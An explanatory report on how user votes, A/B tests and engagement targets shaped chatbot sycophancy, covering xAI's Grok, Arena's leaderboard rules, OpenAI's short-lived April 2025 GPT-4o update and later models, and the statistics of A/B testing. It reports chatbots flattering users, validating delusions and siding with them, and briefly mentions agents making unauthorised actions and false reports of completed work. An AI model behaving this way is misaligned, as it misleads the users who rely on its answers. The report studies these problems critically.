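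Showing that user votes selected for sycophancy would require data on the versions that lost. Suppose xAI tried five preliminary versions. If all five had sycophancy rates near 0.2, choosing among them made no difference to sycophancy. If the winner had a rate of 0.2 and the other four were near 0.1, selection would be a much better explanation for the released model's rate. xAI published results only for the model it released, and did not say that it used the votes to choose between versions.

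The two measurements also cover different prompts, since most people who talk to Grok aren't suggesting wrong answers to chemistry questions. If 5% of live prompts contained such a mistake and Grok 4.1 won all of those comparisons by agreeing with it, its win rate in an otherwise even contest would rise from 50% to only 52.5%. Most of the preference for Grok 4.1 must have come from something else, such as better writing or the lower rate of factual errors that xAI also reported. It could still have come from more general flattery, such as praise in every reply, which the chemistry question doesn't test.

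xAI could settle much of this with data it probably has. It could score each preliminary version for sycophancy, and it could check whether Grok 4.1's lead was larger in conversations where the user was wrong.

### What changed in 2026

Sycophancy on factual questions turned out to be fairly easy to train away. For the next major version, Grok 4.20, xAI had an AI judge rate undesirable behaviour and reduced the reward accordingly (*Grok 4.20 System Card*, 2026). The model changed its answer to suit the user in 4% of cases. In simulated conversations with deluded users, it validated the delusion in 2%, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1.

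Scores on another of xAI's tests hardly changed. The test gives the model the same question from two users with opposite beliefs, for instance about whether aliens are real, and measures how often the two replies differ substantially. The rate was 36% for Grok 4 and 35% for Grok 4.20, or 38% when several copies of the model worked together. A company can evidently fix the form of sycophancy that it penalises without changing a related form. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04%, but on a new internal test in which the user confidently asserts a wrong answer, so the result is weak evidence of how models respond to people's opinions.

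Other developers now make some of their repeated attempts in public, where outsiders can at least count them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists five dated versions of Amazon's "nova-experimental-chat" between October 2025 and March 2026, and a similar series of previews of Baidu's Ernie 5.0.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several anonymous variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but Arena did neither. Since September 2025, it has instead marked scores based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but developers can still choose the variant whose personality voters prefer.

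The rules now address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a model on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if the released model differs. As recently as April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also let developers choose a system prompt for the test of a public model, which could have given the model a manner that only voters saw. The later rules omit that provision.

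Arena has also changed how it collects votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through, and in May it started counting those votes. It found that people favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases in the same way as for style. The second bias makes personality harder to test, since a new manner may lose votes at first only because it differs from the earlier replies.

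A newer leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, relies less on votes and more on what happens during a task, such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. These signals can mislead as well. Arena's first measure of how well models take correction counted only whether they fixed mistakes that users pointed out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September, Arena revised the measure to give credit for getting things right the first time. In October, it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports of completed work. These failures matter a great deal for agents, but the index wouldn't detect flattery by a chatbot, such as praise for a bad poem.

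## ChatGPT's usage goals and the April 2025 update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company putting user metrics ahead of the judgment of staff who disliked a chatbot's manner. OpenAI has published its own account, executives have spoken to reporters under their own names, and other employees have spoken anonymously. The source of each claim matters because OpenAI has a reputation to protect and outsiders can't question anonymous employees. The fullest account is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

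### Counting return visits

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, according to Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 after working on consumer products at Dropbox and Instacart and became head of ChatGPT in 2025. "This was controversial at the time," he told the Times. Until then, OpenAI had cared about whether its researchers' demonstrations impressed people, and some colleagues asked why it mattered if anyone used ChatGPT.

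By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who don't attribute this to a particular employee. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, confirmed that the company pays attention to whether users return and called its aim "healthy engagement".

OpenAI tracked usage in A/B tests and on internal dashboards. Some claims about GPT-4o's effect on usage come from the tests and others from the dashboards. The tests are much stronger evidence because a new feature, a burst of publicity or the start of a school term can raise the total number of daily users shown on a dashboard, but not the gap between test groups.

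### Training on side-by-side votes

Users' votes had influenced GPT-4o since before its launch in May 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts the article's text.

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies to the same message and asks which is better. According to people involved in the training, it did this millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the choices. Staff called the method *local user preference optimization*, or LUPO. "Local" presumably means that each vote concerns one reply at one point in a conversation. If users answered a million comparisons a day, OpenAI would collect 100,000 votes, the number of hearts in Meta's training set, in less than three hours.

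People who worked on the model told the Journal that prerelease versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered an anonymous version on Arena, the public voting site, it did far better than they had expected. The training had evidently improved something that voters noticed but the internal tests didn't measure. The model's manner is the obvious candidate, though clearer writing or better everyday advice would produce the same pattern.

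Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using them in the post-training of later updates because GPT-4o was so successful with users. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that once a model is trained to share users' preferences, "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". Concern about chatbots designed to keep people coming back predated these warnings. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, examined Replika, a companion app that used an early OpenAI model. She told the Times that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

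The votes also seemed to help commercially. A person who worked on GPT-4o said that the rise in daily users was not just statistically significant but "like a 'wow' bump". The rise was measured on the dashboards, however, and GPT-4o could also handle speech and images, which may have attracted people regardless of its personality. The quotation is good evidence that staff believed user signals increased usage, but weaker evidence that the signals actually had that effect.

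These votes are a different signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI added to the reward in April 2025. OpenAI had already been training the model on users' tastes for about a year, and the April update increased their influence.

### How HH won

For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They wanted improvements in science, coding and qualities that are harder to define, such as intuition, and they were also working on the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. They gave the few versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations to some users in an A/B test, and the clear winner was one that staff came to call HH.

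Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the last check. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. OpenAI's post describes the same decision, but some details differ.

| | OpenAI's post | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the A/B test | Seemed to like the new model | Preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily (four employees) |
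| Testers' objection | Some felt the model was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and the team opened a Slack channel about sycophancy (three employees) |
| Reason for the launch | Positive signals from users who tried it | Performance metrics outweighed the team's impression |
| Fault in training | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | Too much weight on exchanges that users had liked |

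The two accounts agree that favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI had little reason to invent this, since it called its own decision "the wrong call". The claim about daily return is less certain because it depends on the four employees' account. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure usage patterns, but its post doesn't say that HH raised return visits. Neither account gives the size of the increase, the number of users or the length of the test, so outsiders can't work out how much of HH's lead was due to chance.

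The disagreement about sycophancy matters more. OpenAI overlooked the problem if nobody had identified it before launch, but went ahead despite a specific warning if the team responsible for tone had a discussion channel devoted to it. The accounts can both be true if the discussion took place outside the formal hands-on testing. OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and adds that some of its expert testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Those two concerns are hard to separate because the change in tone consisted largely of praise.

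OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". By this account, the testers had only their impressions to set against numerical results, but they could have collected numbers too. If two people had read 200 replies from HH and 200 from the current version without knowing which was which, and marked each instance of unearned praise, the team would have had its own figure within a day or two.

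### How separate changes can add up

The A/B test explains why OpenAI released HH, but not why HH was so flattering. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory, had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. It believed the combination had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

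An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to allow flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below a frank one. A new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering reply 0.2 points higher than the frank one, and a second change has the same effect. If engineers test either change alone, the frank reply still leads by 0.1 points, so training still discourages flattery and the change looks safe. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 points, and training begins to encourage it. Separate tests could show the margin shrinking from 0.3 to 0.1 points each time, but not the reversal.

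According to the Times's simpler explanation, engineers had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. This fits OpenAI's account but leaves out the other changes. OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

The system prompt is a rival, or perhaps additional, explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the updated model's hidden instructions. The instructions were to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". Pliny compared them with the instructions in use after the rollback and found that the wording had changed. An instruction like that could well encourage agreement. But OpenAI edited the system prompt as an emergency measure before it withdrew the model, so the two prompts would be expected to differ even if the old wording had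 been there for months and caused no trouble. Blaming the prompt for the change in April would require evidence that the instruction was new that week.

### Four days in April

OpenAI released HH over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started at once. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

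According to OpenAI, it was clear by Sunday that the model's behaviour was not meeting expectations. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman said in a post quoted by Fortune that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day.

People in the test liked HH and the public hated it within hours, but the two groups gave different kinds of evidence. The test measured an average over many ordinary conversations, in which a little extra praise might go unnoticed or be pleasant. The complaints came from what the Times calls OpenAI's "most vocal users", who had read one another's examples and were looking for more. The average user may have gone on liking HH throughout the weekend. OpenAI says it monitored usage and feedback over those two days,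 but neither it nor the Times reports that ratings or return visits fell. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI withdrew HH because of the complaints, not because of a reversal in the metric that had favoured it.

### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

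Going back one version can therefore leave a chatbot more flattering than it was a few months before. Suppose unearned praise appeared in 5% of replies in January, 8% under GG and 15% under HH. Replacing HH with GG nearly halves the rate, so users will think the problem is fixed, but the rate is still well above January's. GG also becomes the control in the next A/B test. If the company's guardrail requires each new version to be no more sycophantic than the current one, a candidate at 8% passes. A guardrail based on the January version, or on a fixed limit below 8%, would reject it.

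*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contradicts this history. It says that OpenAI reverted to a version dated 20 November 2024. If so, OpenAI also undid the March changes, and the argument about the baseline fails. But OpenAI wrote in its post that it returned to "the previous GPT‑4o version", which can't be the November one if OpenAI updated the model again in January and March. The Times also had access to employees who knew the internal names of the versions, so its account is more credible.

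A chat log quoted in a lawsuit provides a small piece of evidence about GG. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. The complaint describes the late-April update as making the chatbot more sycophantic. As an example of the model's manner by the end of that month, it quotes a conversation in which Carrier said that her girlfriend's mother was angry with her. GPT-4o, having heard only one side, answered, "if she's mad that's on her". That conversation took place on 21 April, three days before OpenAI began releasing HH, so the reply came from GG unless Carrier was in the A/B test. One exchange can't establish how often GG took users' side, but the behaviour did not begin with HH or end with its withdrawal.

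It is unclear how long GG's manner lasted. The complaint lists further updates in May, June and July, but OpenAI has not published sycophancy rates for each version.

### GPT-5 and the demand for GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default. It described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and sparing with emoji, and the Times reports that the model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI replaced a model that many users loved with one it knew would praise them less, which is important evidence that it did not always choose whatever manner kept people talking.

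Users reacted fiercely when OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5. Platformer, a technology newsletter, described the backlash, though it considered GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing. Many people said the new model was cold. One wrote in a question-and-answer session with Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend". Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he acknowledged the company had botched the release.

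OpenAI (2026) later explained the reversal when it announced GPT-4o's retirement. Some Plus and Pro subscribers had said that they needed more time to move uses such as creative ideation to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The first reason is practical and would apply to any tool withdrawn without notice, so not every request for GPT-4o was a request for flattery.

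This influence also differed from an A/B test, because the people who complained were not a random sample and no metric prompted the decision. Public complaints had helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw a flattering model in April, and in August they led it to bring back the product line that model belonged to. Both groups of complainers may have been small compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. They did not necessarily disagree, since someone can dislike excessive praise for a bad business idea and still miss a warm companion.

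Growth also disappointed OpenAI. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* (Palazzolo and Drew) dates the slowdown to GPT-5's release, when users complained that its personality was colder and that its abilities had improved less than they expected. Competition is another possible explanation. Google released a popular image generator a few weeks after GPT-5, and its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. An A/B test of a warmer and a colder GPT-5 could have separated the effect of personality from the other factors. If OpenAI ran one, it has not published the result.

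### A target of 5% more daily users

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", an internal alarm, in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the Times. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, including one to increase daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

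A company-wide target like this can influence the choice between model versions because the number of daily users is a product of two things:

daily users = people who use the chatbot in a given week × average share of days on which they use it

If 800 million people use ChatGPT in a week, on an average of 3 days each, it has about 343 million users a day. A 5% increase would add about 17 million. OpenAI could achieve this by attracting 5% more people, or by getting the same people to use ChatGPT on an average of 3.15 days a week. A release test is well suited to measuring changes in how often people use it. Five successive releases that each raised the average by 1% would be enough to meet the target, so a team told to meet it has a reason to favour any version that raises the average even slightly.

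No one has reported that the memo included an instruction to make ChatGPT more flattering, and faster replies or fewer errors would also bring people back. But Turley linked the problem to the safer model's failure to connect with users, which makes the way the model talks to them an obvious thing to change.

OpenAI was relaxing its approach to personality in the same month. Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" some users had experienced, and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had also declared a code orange in the spring, to devote more resources to understanding and fixing sycophancy. About six months later, OpenAI raised the same kind of alarm because it was worried that the chatbot lacked warmth.

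### The December "code red"

At the start of December, Altman declared another "code red". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company uses the label to tell employees to drop less important work and focus on a single goal. This time the goal was to improve ChatGPT, and Altman wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

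AP summarised the memo as a call for better speed, reliability and personalisation. The Journal later reported more specifically that the top priority was to improve the models through "better use of user signals". Altman's example of success was that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". Signals of this kind had helped make GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic.

OpenAI had reasons to think it could use signals from users more safely. It told the Journal that it had adjusted training so that user feedback did not become too powerful. A spokeswoman said expert review and extensive testing allowed it to make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". User signals also have many legitimate uses. For instance, engineers can read conversations that received a thumbs-down to find factual errors, without rewarding a model for praise.

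Still, Arena was a poor choice of measure for a company trying to avoid another update like April's, because its voters tend to favor undeserved agreement. Flattery can raise a model's rank, though a model can rank highly without it. OpenAI has not published how much weight it now gives to user feedback, so outsiders can judge the safeguard only by testing the finished models.

OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's admirers partly by adding settings. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considered their feedback when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose a base style such as "friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This is a sensible way to serve people with different preferences, because users who like warmth can have it without making the chatbot warmer for everyone else. The company must still choose a default for those who never open the settings.

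Later usage figures were mixed. Palazzolo and Drew put weekly users at 910 million in early 2026, a record but short of the billion that OpenAI's leaders had wanted by the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) also relays the missed target. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that Altman told staff ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. None of these figures measures daily users, so they don't show whether OpenAI met Turley's 5% goal. They also don't show whether a friendlier manner helped, since OpenAI had been working on speed and reliability as well.

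### The end of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chatted with it each day. That could be hundreds of thousands of people, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima, which reprinted a Wall Street Journal report.

The 0.1% share understates how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if OpenAI had offered it on equal terms. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat.

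The users who remained were very loyal. One wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune, that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". If 500,000 of them each paid $20 a month, they brought in $10 million a month, although many would presumably have kept their subscriptions without GPT-4o. A company guided only by user loyalty would have had some reason to keep the model available.

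People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had given another reason in internal meetings. The officials reportedly said that OpenAI found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move users to safer models. This account is anonymous and second-hand, but it is consistent with the company's earlier decision to make GPT-5 less agreeable. Concern about lawsuits may also have contributed, since several families were already suing OpenAI over the model.

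### What the lawsuits have added

Those lawsuits are potentially the best source of new evidence, because courts can order a company to hand over internal records. So far, the complaints mostly contain allegations about motive. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation representing Carrier's mother, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement" and foster emotional dependency. It cites OpenAI's release notes, which described the November 2024 update as making the model's writing more natural and "audience-aware", and an increase in emoji in January 2025. This evidence shows that OpenAI knowingly changed the model's manner, but not that it did so to raise retention, since people might want natural writing for its own sake.

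The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has a similar limit. It asserts personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that the party believes it to be true but does not know it first-hand. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the complaint draws on a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". People often ask a chatbot whether it can help or whether they have understood something correctly, and the right answer is usually yes, so the ratio would be informative only alongside the ratio for a knowledgeable person answering the same questions.

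Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. New York's attorney general has asked for documents on engagement and flattery, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. The most useful documents would be the A/B results and sycophancy scores for every candidate in the April test.

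### Metrics, design and the choice of HH

OpenAI's staff were also shaping ChatGPT's personality on purpose. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that over several years the Model Behavior team had helped turn the chatbot from a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. Since warmth was a design goal, we can explain why ChatGPT became friendlier without a theory about retention. But deliberate design is a poor explanation for HH, because the team in charge of the design objected to HH.

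HH might also have won its test for reasons unrelated to flattery. The candidates differed in their recipes for science and coding, so users may have returned for HH's better answers despite the praise. OpenAI could check this by looking at comparisons in which neither version praised the user. If HH won those just as often, its better answers were probably responsible. Either way, selecting HH changed ChatGPT's personality, because the company could not release its answers without its manner. Training out the flattery would have preserved most of the gain if better answers had produced it, but would have eliminated the gain if flattery had.

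The missing data on the other finalists also limit the case. If all of them flattered users as much as HH did, the fault lay in the training they shared, and the A/B test did little harm by picking one over another. However, OpenAI could have rejected them all and kept GG, which was already running and whose tone the testers evidently preferred. The company's explicit account of that choice supports the conclusion that it replaced GG with a more sycophantic model because the users who tried the new model had responded well. That is a stronger conclusion than any of the lawsuits support.

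The claim that metrics decided ChatGPT's personality in general is much harder to support. OpenAI withdrew HH after four days, made GPT-5 less agreeable and eventually retired GPT-4o, and no rating or retention figure appears to have been the reason for any of these decisions. Usage targets seem to have been more of a recurring pressure, strongest when growth was slow. In his message after GPT-5, Turley treated a safer chatbot's failure to connect with users as a problem to fix, and within two months Altman was asking for better use of the signals that had contributed to the trouble in April.

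## Errors that make the winning version look better than it is

The size of a gain matters most when a company has to weigh it against something else. A team might accept a little more flattery for 6% higher retention, but not for 1%. Several common errors make the winning version's gain look larger or more certain than it is. They can occur in tests of any product, and most have a known remedy.

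### The winner's curse

Suppose a company tests five variants that are all exactly as good as the current version. It measures each variant's lift independently, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. By chance, the best of the five will show a lift of about 1.16 points on average. Each variant has a 2.5% chance of a measured lift more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, so the chance that at least one looks significantly better is 1 − 0.975^5, or about 12%.

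This is the *winner's curse*. The winning variant has usually had some good luck, which won't recur when the company releases it to everyone. If all five variants share one control group, the average excess falls to about 0.82 points, because chance variation in the control group then affects every lift equally.

The *Bonferroni correction* reduces the false alarms. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one measured if the variants were equal, is below 0.05. The correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons, so with five variants the company would require 0.01, and the 12% chance falls to about 2.5%. The same problem arises when a company compares one variant on many metrics. With ten unrelated user signals and no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is 22%.

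A stricter significance threshold doesn't correct an exaggerated lift, and small tests exaggerate lifts the most. In Slingshot's first test of its chatbot Ash, the standard error was 5 points, so a lift had to reach 9.8% to count as significant. If a variant's true lift were 2%, any significant gain would be at least 4.9 times the true lift.

In an extreme example from Kohavi (2022), a test with 80 users per variant produced a statistically significant improvement of 337%. Reliably detecting a 10% improvement would have required more than 41,642 users per variant. Kohavi estimates that such a result has at least a 63% risk of being a false positive.

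Even very large tests can be too small for some metrics. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight tests of popular web-design changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users. The tests still couldn't measure revenue per user or purchase rates precisely enough in a practical length of time.

### Correcting the winner's lift

One remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls a measured lift towards the average by an amount that depends on the noise. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe a version equivalent to this:

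corrected lift = average + w × (measured lift − average), where w = v / (v + s²)

In this formula, v is the variance of the true lifts among variants and s is the standard error of the measurement, so w is the metric's reliability. A noisier test brings the corrected lift closer to the average.

The winning prompt in Ash's first test had a measured lift of 5.91%. If we assume that true lifts average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, w is 4/(4 + 25), or 0.14, and the corrected lift is only 0.8%. If we also assume normal distributions, there is about a 67% chance that the prompt was better than the old one. Adopting it was a reasonable bet, since it had also passed the safety checks, but 5.91% was a poor forecast of Slingshot's gain.

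The correction matters much less for Meta's larger tests. The best breadth result among its eight public versions was 8.8%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. If we estimate v from the eight results and shrink the best one towards their average, the corrected lift is about 7.9%.

With only a few variants, v is hard to estimate, and using the same w for every variant can shrink a truly exceptional one too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) offers a solution developed at Meta. The method shrinks measured lifts towards zero and replaces v with (measured lift² + v)/4, so that larger lifts shrink by a smaller proportion. For Ash's winning prompt, this gives a corrected lift of 1.7%.

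Mudd and colleagues tested their method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on fresh samples. Ordinary shrinkage predicted the second result with 12% less error on average than taking the first result at face value, and their method with 21% less. The second results were noisy too, so no method could have predicted them perfectly.

A confirmation test needs no assumptions about v. The company picks a winner, compares it with the current version on new users, and reports only the result of this second test. For the five equal variants, the expected lift in the second test is zero. This method takes more time and more users.

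If the company can't run a second test, it can pick the winner with half its users and measure the lift on the other half. *Cross-fitting* then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In simulations with two variants, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting was best at removing the bias when the variants were similar, while the uncorrected lift did well when they were far apart.

In the same simulations, picking the variant with the highest uncorrected result worked better than choosing by shrinkage or cross-fitting. Suppose variant A truly adds 1 point and variant B adds 2, but the test measures them at 3 and 2.5. The company releases A and overstates its lift by 2 points. It also misses the extra point that B would have brought, a loss that decision theorists call *regret*. A correction can reduce the overstatement, but the company would need a more precise test to make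 the right choice more often.

The curse also accumulates when a company adds up its successes. *MUSE* (2025) notes that Lee and Shen studied this problem in 2018, for totals that include only significant experiments. Suppose a company tests 20 useless changes, each with a standard error of 1 point, and releases every change with a positive result. Its reported gains will add up to about 8 points on average, though nothing has improved. To measure the real total, the company can keep a small random group on the old version all year and compare that group with everyone else at the end.

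### Repeated looks

A 95% confidence interval is valid only if the company decides in advance how long to run the test. Many teams watch the results on a dashboard and are tempted to stop as soon as the new variant is significantly ahead. Early results swing widely, so each look is another chance for the variant to cross the threshold by luck. A team that does this stops after a lucky swing but keeps going after an unlucky one, so the winner's measured lead tends to be too large.

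The table shows how likely a team is to find a significant difference, in either direction, between two identical variants if it stops the test at the first significant result.

| Equally spaced looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, simulated a team that checks for significance after every observation. By 10,000 observations, the false-positive rate was more than double its intended level. With unlimited time, the team is certain to find a significant difference, even if the two versions perform equally. Early stopping also exaggerates the lift, because the standard error is largest at the start, so only a big lead can reach significance.

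Johari and colleagues' remedy is *always-valid inference*, which keeps the false-positive rate within its limit no matter when the team stops the test. Their method divides the probability of the data if the variants differ, averaged over a range of possible differences, by the probability of the data if they don't. If the variants don't differ, this ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt. Whatever the gambler's strategy, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check as often as it likes and stop when the ratio reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive.

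This freedom requires stronger evidence. If the test averages over possible differences using a normal distribution, the lead must be at least 3 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single planned look. A rise in next-day retention from 40% to 42%, with 10,000 users per group, is a lead of about 2.9 standard errors. That would be convincing in a test of fixed length, but a team that had been checking the results every day would have to keep the test running.

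Johari and colleagues compared the two approaches using data from more than 40,000 past experiments. Their test sometimes needed two to three times as many users as a fixed test whose planners knew the effect size in advance. It was typically much shorter than the fixed test when the planners' guess was off by 30% or 50%. Adobe has since built the same idea into a commercial testing service, which Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*.

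The simpler alternative is to set the test's length in advance and keep to it. Meta's seven-day engagement tests and Slingshot's 48-hour tests avoid this error as long as nobody ends a test early because the numbers look good.

### Many messages from one person

A chatbot test can contain a million messages but far fewer people. Messages from the same person aren't independent, since some users heart replies often and others never do. If chance puts a few enthusiastic users in the test group, all their hearts count in the new variant's favour. Treating each message as independent doesn't change the estimated lift, but makes it look more certain than it is.

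Meta's test of chatbots trained on heart reactions has this problem. Han and colleagues assigned users at random, but their significance calculation treats a million prompts in each group as independent. The baseline's heart rate was 0.1%, and the moderate candidate's was 9.7% higher, at 0.1097%. The calculation runs as follows:

standard error = √(2 × 0.00105 × 0.99895 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0000458

z = 0.000097 / 0.0000458 ≈ 2.12

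A z of 2.12 means that the difference is 2.12 standard errors from zero, which gives the published p-value of 0.034.

To allow for repeated messages, statisticians multiply the variance by an inflation factor. If every user sends m messages, it is:

inflation = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two replies to the same user in whether they get a heart. With 21 messages per user and a correlation of just 0.01, the inflation is 1.2. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.2, z falls to 1.93, and the p-value rises to 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

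The true inflation is unknown, because Han and colleagues report neither the number of users nor how strongly hearts cluster among them. An inflation above about 1.17 would make the moderate candidate's result non-significant. The aggressive candidate's 28% gain is much more secure, since it would remain significant at any inflation up to nearly 9.

The usual remedy is to calculate uncertainty from differences between users. In Meta's later engagement tests, Nie and colleagues calculated one total or average per person, then measured how much these varied within each group. For hearts per message, a company can instead redraw users at random, keeping all of each person's messages together, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the lift varies.

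### Counting only those who stay

A metric that covers only people who remain active loses the protection of random assignment, because the variant itself affects who remains.

Suppose 500 users average 20 minutes a week, or 10,000 minutes in total. A new variant drives away 50 of them, who each used the chatbot for 2 minutes a week. The remaining 450 still spend 9,900 minutes, so engagement depth, the average time per active user, rises 10% to 22 minutes even though nobody uses the chatbot more.

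Engagement breadth, which counts active days across the whole group, shows the loss. If the 50 light users each came on one day a week and the others came on four, losing the light users lowers breadth from 52.9% to 51.4%, a lift of −2.7%, compared with +10% for depth. The company could also divide total minutes by everyone it assigned to the variant. That figure falls from 20 to 19.8, so losing people doesn't improve it.

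With version 15 of Meta's AI characters, depth rose by 5.0%, but breadth rose by only 0.4%, which was not significant. For departures alone to raise depth by 5%, at least 4.8% of active users would have had to leave. Each had been active on at least one day, so their leaving would have cut breadth by at least 0.7%, which is outside its margin of error. Departures therefore can't explain the whole gain in depth. Some light users could still have left while regular users came on more days. Meta could settle this by publishing the share of assigned users who were active at all.

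Ratings have the same weakness. If a variant annoys its critics so much that they leave without clicking thumbs-down, the share of positive ratings goes up. A company can check for this by also counting the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings per user assigned to each variant.

### Novelty and habit

People may use a new version more often just because it is new. A chatbot that starts making jokes might amuse users for two days and bore them by the second week. In a short test, this *novelty effect* can look like a lasting gain.

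Suppose a new chatbot personality raises daily use by 4% on the first day, and the gain halves every day after that. The average gain is 3% over two days, 1.1% over a week and 0.3% over four weeks. A company that ran only a two-day test would expect about ten times the gain it would see over four weeks.

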